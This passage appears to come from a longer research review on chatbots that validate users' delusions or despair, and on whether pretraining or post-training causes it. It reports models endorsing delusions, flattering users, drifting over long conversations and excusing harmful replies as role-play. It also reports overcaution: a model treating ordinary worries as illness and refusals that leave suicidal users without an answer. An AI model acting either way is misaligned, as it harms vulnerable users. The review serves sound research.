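Aquilina and colleagues found a gap between GPT-5.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open models. Later training probably explains most of it, since developers pretrain on broadly similar public text. It is less clear what the gap shows about where the validation came from.

### Making the user's opinion irrelevant

Wei and colleagues, who measured the PaLM models' agreement with users, also proposed an early remedy in 2023. They took claims with known answers from public language datasets, such as a claim that a film review is negative, and added an invented user who agreed or disagreed at random. They then briefly fine-tuned the models to judge these claims. Because the user's opinion was unrelated to the right answer, the models could reduce their error only by ignoring it. Afterward, the models repeated users' opinions less often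 on questions they hadn't trained on.

The remedy might also have taught models to contradict people. Wei and colleagues tested whether models rejected false sums that a user endorsed, but not whether they accepted true ones. Small models could reject 49 + 48 = 2 million but couldn't reliably confirm that 49 + 48 = 97, even with no user opinion in the prompt. The tests also all used one prompt format.

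With delusions, the chatbot also has to decide how much of the headlights story to believe, a problem these examples don't cover. A rule that users' opinions are irrelevant doesn't help it do that or answer the man kindly.

### OpenAI's work with clinicians

OpenAI later trained ChatGPT to handle such conversations. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company defined the kinds of harm, measured them, and checked its definitions with outside experts. It then post-trained the model, changed the product, and measured again. Written guides described good and bad replies in three areas: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

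More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part. Some wrote ideal replies, the kind of material used in supervised fine-tuning. Others rated the safety of replies from different models, much as raters do for preference training. OpenAI hasn't published how much of this material went into training.

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues, 2025) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, so the two groups would number about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

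OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT's default model before and after the update by the percentage of replies that a grading model rated acceptable under OpenAI's policies.

| Test | 15 August 2025 | 3 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 27.3 | 92.6 |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7 | 97.6 |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 87.4 | 93.3 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5 | 89.0 |

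Failures on the test of delusions, psychosis and mania fell from 72.7% to 7.4% between two versions of GPT-5 Instant seven weeks apart. The pretraining text had presumably not changed, so this is better evidence about later training than a comparison between different companies' models.

The size of the improvement is less certain. OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which favours any later version. It estimates that unsatisfactory replies to such conversations fell by 65% in real ChatGPT traffic. In difficult mental-health conversations, clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies from the October model than from GPT-4o, but they agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of judgements.

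One of OpenAI's sample replies shows what the training aims for. It answers a user who believes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledges the fear and then continues: "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It explains that stress can make ordinary things seem hostile, and suggests contacting a doctor, a friend or a crisis line. This separates the feeling from the belief, as Linehan's therapy does. But the reply denies the belief outright without asking what led to it, whereas the psychiatrists whom Zangrilli and colleagues recorded mostly asked. It also ends by inviting the user to keep talking to the chatbot.

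### Comparing released models

Outside researchers had tested eight models from several companies before that update. For *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) wrote 16 conversations of 12 turns each, in which a user drifts into a delusion and then proposes to act on it. A judge model scored each reply from 0, for challenging the belief, to 2, for agreeing with it or elaborating on it. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.26, GPT-5 0.42, GPT-4o 1.08 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.34. The models did worse overall when the user disguised the delusion and the harmful plan as ordinary requests.

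In late August 2025, Shen and colleagues sent single messages, 79 with psychotic content and 79 matched ordinary ones, to three versions of ChatGPT, and clinicians rated the replies blind. The odds of a less appropriate rating were higher for replies to the psychotic messages, by a factor of 9 for GPT-5, 14 for GPT-4o and 43 for the free version. The intervals for GPT-5 (4 to 21) and GPT-4o (6 to 37) overlap too much to show which was better. By the time the study came out in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026, OpenAI had released at least two newer versions, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026).

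Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, studied when models detect that something is wrong. They sent the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, to 15 models. The invented user, who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, starts with a question about online privacy and gradually comes to believe that technology is targeting him. Four trained psychology students rated every reply on a scale from naive engagement to a stable clinical view of the user's state. The table gives the first day a model raised a possible mental-health problem and the number of days it advised him to limit or stop talking to chatbots.

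| Model | First clinical framing | Days advising a break from chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Day 6 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Day 21 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 | Never | 0 |

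Sterna and colleagues sort these results into four trajectories. Haiku 4.5 treated the user as ill too early. The GPT-5.1 models recognised the problem but never told him to step back from the chatbot. GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several older Claude models recognised it late and inconsistently. The four models in the last row helped build the delusion. Each model had only one conversation, and the script didn't adapt to its replies, so a second script might well change the order.

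Claude Sonnet 4 did best in Au Yeung and colleagues' test but never recognised the problem in Sterna and colleagues' test, probably because of how the user speaks. Sterna and colleagues' user mostly asks questions, such as whether his phone is listening or whether algorithms have shaped his coworkers' opinions. Each question has a reasonable factual answer, and the models that took him at face value mainly explained how things work. A model can learn to challenge a stated delusion without learning to notice one that develops over weeks of sensible questions.

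*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on passages from the donated chat logs described earlier, covering 18 of the 19 people. In each test, a model read part of the original transcript, ending with a message from the user, and wrote the next reply. The next test returned to the original transcript, without the model's reply. GPT-5.1 judged whether each reply showed any of 16 behaviours. The original chatbots' replies showed delusional behaviours, such as endorsing the user's delusion, 86% of the time, partly because the researchers had picked harmful passages.

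On the same passages, the rate rose from 32% for GPT-4 Turbo to 50% for GPT-4o, then fell to 16% for GPT-5.4. It was 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% for Grok 4.20 with reasoning turned off. Neither size nor release date reliably predicted a model's rate, and newer Gemini models didn't consistently improve on older ones. A model with a low rate can still be unsafe. Qwen3.5-9B showed delusional behaviours in about 13% of replies, yet it discouraged harm in only 5% of the replies where the researchers looked for this, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4.

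### What developers reported in 2026

System cards, the reports that developers publish on tests of a new model, cover suicide more fully than delusions. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its 4.5-generation models responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of requests that clearly involved risk, such as requests for methods of self-harm. Its previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 97.2%. Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of benign requests on related subjects, such as research on suicide prevention.

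Later models did not improve steadily. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than their predecessors. It largely fixed this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat website, but that change doesn't help people who use the models through other companies' products. The next version, Claude Fable 5.1, shares its weights with Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026), Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and the system prompt again improved the results. The card's mental-health tests cover suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, but it has no separate section on delusions.

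OpenAI made delusions and emotional reliance part of its standard pre-release tests, starting with its safety report on GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra answers challenging requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including when the danger comes from the context rather than an explicit request, and that it makes fewer unnecessary refusals. These results are encouraging, but they combine many kinds of harm, and no outside group seems to have published a test of GPT-6 Astra on delusional users. The most specific evidence on Google's Gemini models comes from outside tests, which suggest that Google has made less progress on delusions than OpenAI or Anthropic.

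### Weakening over long conversations

Testing chatbots on single messages probably makes them look better than they are. Jutla, a co-author of Shen's study, told PsyPost that the study may underestimate the problem for this reason, since many of the known cases involved very long conversations.

Moore and colleagues measured the effect of conversation length by adding earlier messages from the same conversation before each test. With 350 more messages, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. After they adjusted for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had shown the behaviour, 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviours by about 4 percentage points and the rate of claims about a relationship with the user by about 6. Length therefore seems to matter even apart from the chatbot's tendency to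 repeat itself.

A model can recognise that a user is distressed and still fail to steer them towards help. When Aquilina and colleagues asked models to rate the user's distress before replying, the models rated it as at least moderate in 88% to 99% of the final delusional turns. Yet in ordinary runs, OLMo-3-7B steered the user towards help in only 8% of turns in the most dangerous phase of the delusional conversations, compared with 37% when the same person was distressed without a delusion. Aquilina and colleagues suspect the cause is the premises a model has already accepted, which they call "narrative debt".

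OpenAI has worked on long conversations since 2025, and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes its "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses in later chats. Safe replies in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Without the starting rates, these percentages don't show how many failures remain. The notes cover only self-harm and harm to others, so someone whose delusion involves no threat of violence may not benefit.

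### Coldness, needless referral and lost companions

A chatbot can avoid confirming delusions by suspecting every user of having them. On day 3 of Sterna and colleagues' script, the user reports a bad night spent thinking about surveillance and asks whether companies can subtly influence people's habits. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated this as a clinical matter and recommended that he stop the conversation and get help. Many people have such worries without becoming psychotic. Sterna and colleagues argue that someone at this stage needs reassurance that odd experiences are common, and help finding the motivation to see a professional.

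A model can be cautious without being cold, though. Aquilina and colleagues found that Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 both rarely confirmed delusions, but they scored Haiku as more dismissive of users' emotions (0.71 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2). In Sterna and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5 offered a lot of emotional support and still advised a break from chatbots on 23 days. Raters agreed poorly about both dismissiveness and support, so these comparisons are rough.

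In DelusionEval, models refused outright in 13.6% of the replies meant to test whether they validate feelings about self-harm. A refusal can't validate despair, so it lowers the harmful score, but it may also leave a suicidal person without an answer. Developers could also fix one kind of sycophancy and miss the rest, because models' scores on the four tests in Syco-bench are only weakly related. One of those tests covers playing along with delusions, and another covers siding with the user in an argument.

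Some users also want warmer models back. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, many people complained that they had lost a friendlier companion, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Such complaints give a company a commercial reason to keep a warm model available, including to the people most likely to come to harm using it, though they don't show that GPT-4o was good for its users.

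### From removal to cause

A few weeks of post-training may be able to remove a habit learned from trillions of tokens, so its removal doesn't show that post-training caused it. Aquilina and colleagues had the open models judge whether the user was delusional and draft guidance for their own reply before answering. This significantly reduced how often they confirmed delusions, although their weights hadn't changed. Asking them to assess only the user's distress did not have this effect. The models could already write a better reply, but something had to elicit it.

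The method depended on judgements that were often wrong. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the turns without a delusion. Still, if an instruction can reduce a behaviour, we can infer little about where the behaviour came from just because it was easy to remove. Anthropic mostly fixed its suicide and self-harm regressions with a new system prompt, but that doesn't show that the old prompt caused them. Lu and colleagues changed the replies without any training, by holding a model's activations near the Assistant.

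The formula for preference training also implies that the same penalty can reduce validation equally whether the habit came from pretraining or from earlier preference training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two chatbots each endorse delusions in half their replies. The first learned this from its pretraining text. The second endorsed delusions 10% of the time as a base model, and preference training raised the rate to 50%. If a developer now trains both with a penalty of 3 in log-odds on endorsement, both rates fall to about 5%.

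If a model still validates delusions or despair after training, that is also weak evidence that the behaviour came from pretraining. The behaviour may survive because the developer never trained against it, or because another part of post-training keeps restoring it. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that a developer can add sycophancy while trying to improve a model. The effect of corrective training could weaken over long conversations either because pretrained habits return or because the corrective examples were mostly short. In DelusionEval, the earlier replies in the transcript came from another chatbot, mostly GPT-4o, so a model that continues in their style may be copying behaviour that chatbot learned in post-training.

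Some failures seem to come from both pretraining and post-training. Moore and colleagues found that the reasoning of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B often justified harmful replies as creative writing or role-play that complied with safety policies. In one conversation about AI sentience, the model reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" it was alive through the user's love. The story probably comes from pretraining text, while the idea that fiction is exempt from a safety policy more likely comes from post-training.

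Comparisons between companies also assume that their models were trained on similar text. Anthropic describes the training data for Claude Fable 5.1 as a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, which it filters with classifiers. Two companies could start from the same web and train on quite different text. The GPT-5 comparison avoids this problem and shows that later training can largely determine how often a chatbot fails on hard cases, but it can't show why the August version failed so often.

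To find that out, OpenAI would have to run its mental-health test on earlier checkpoints of GPT-5, starting with the base model, much as Yang and colleagues did with the advice questions. The company presumably has the checkpoints, but it has published results only for the finished versions.
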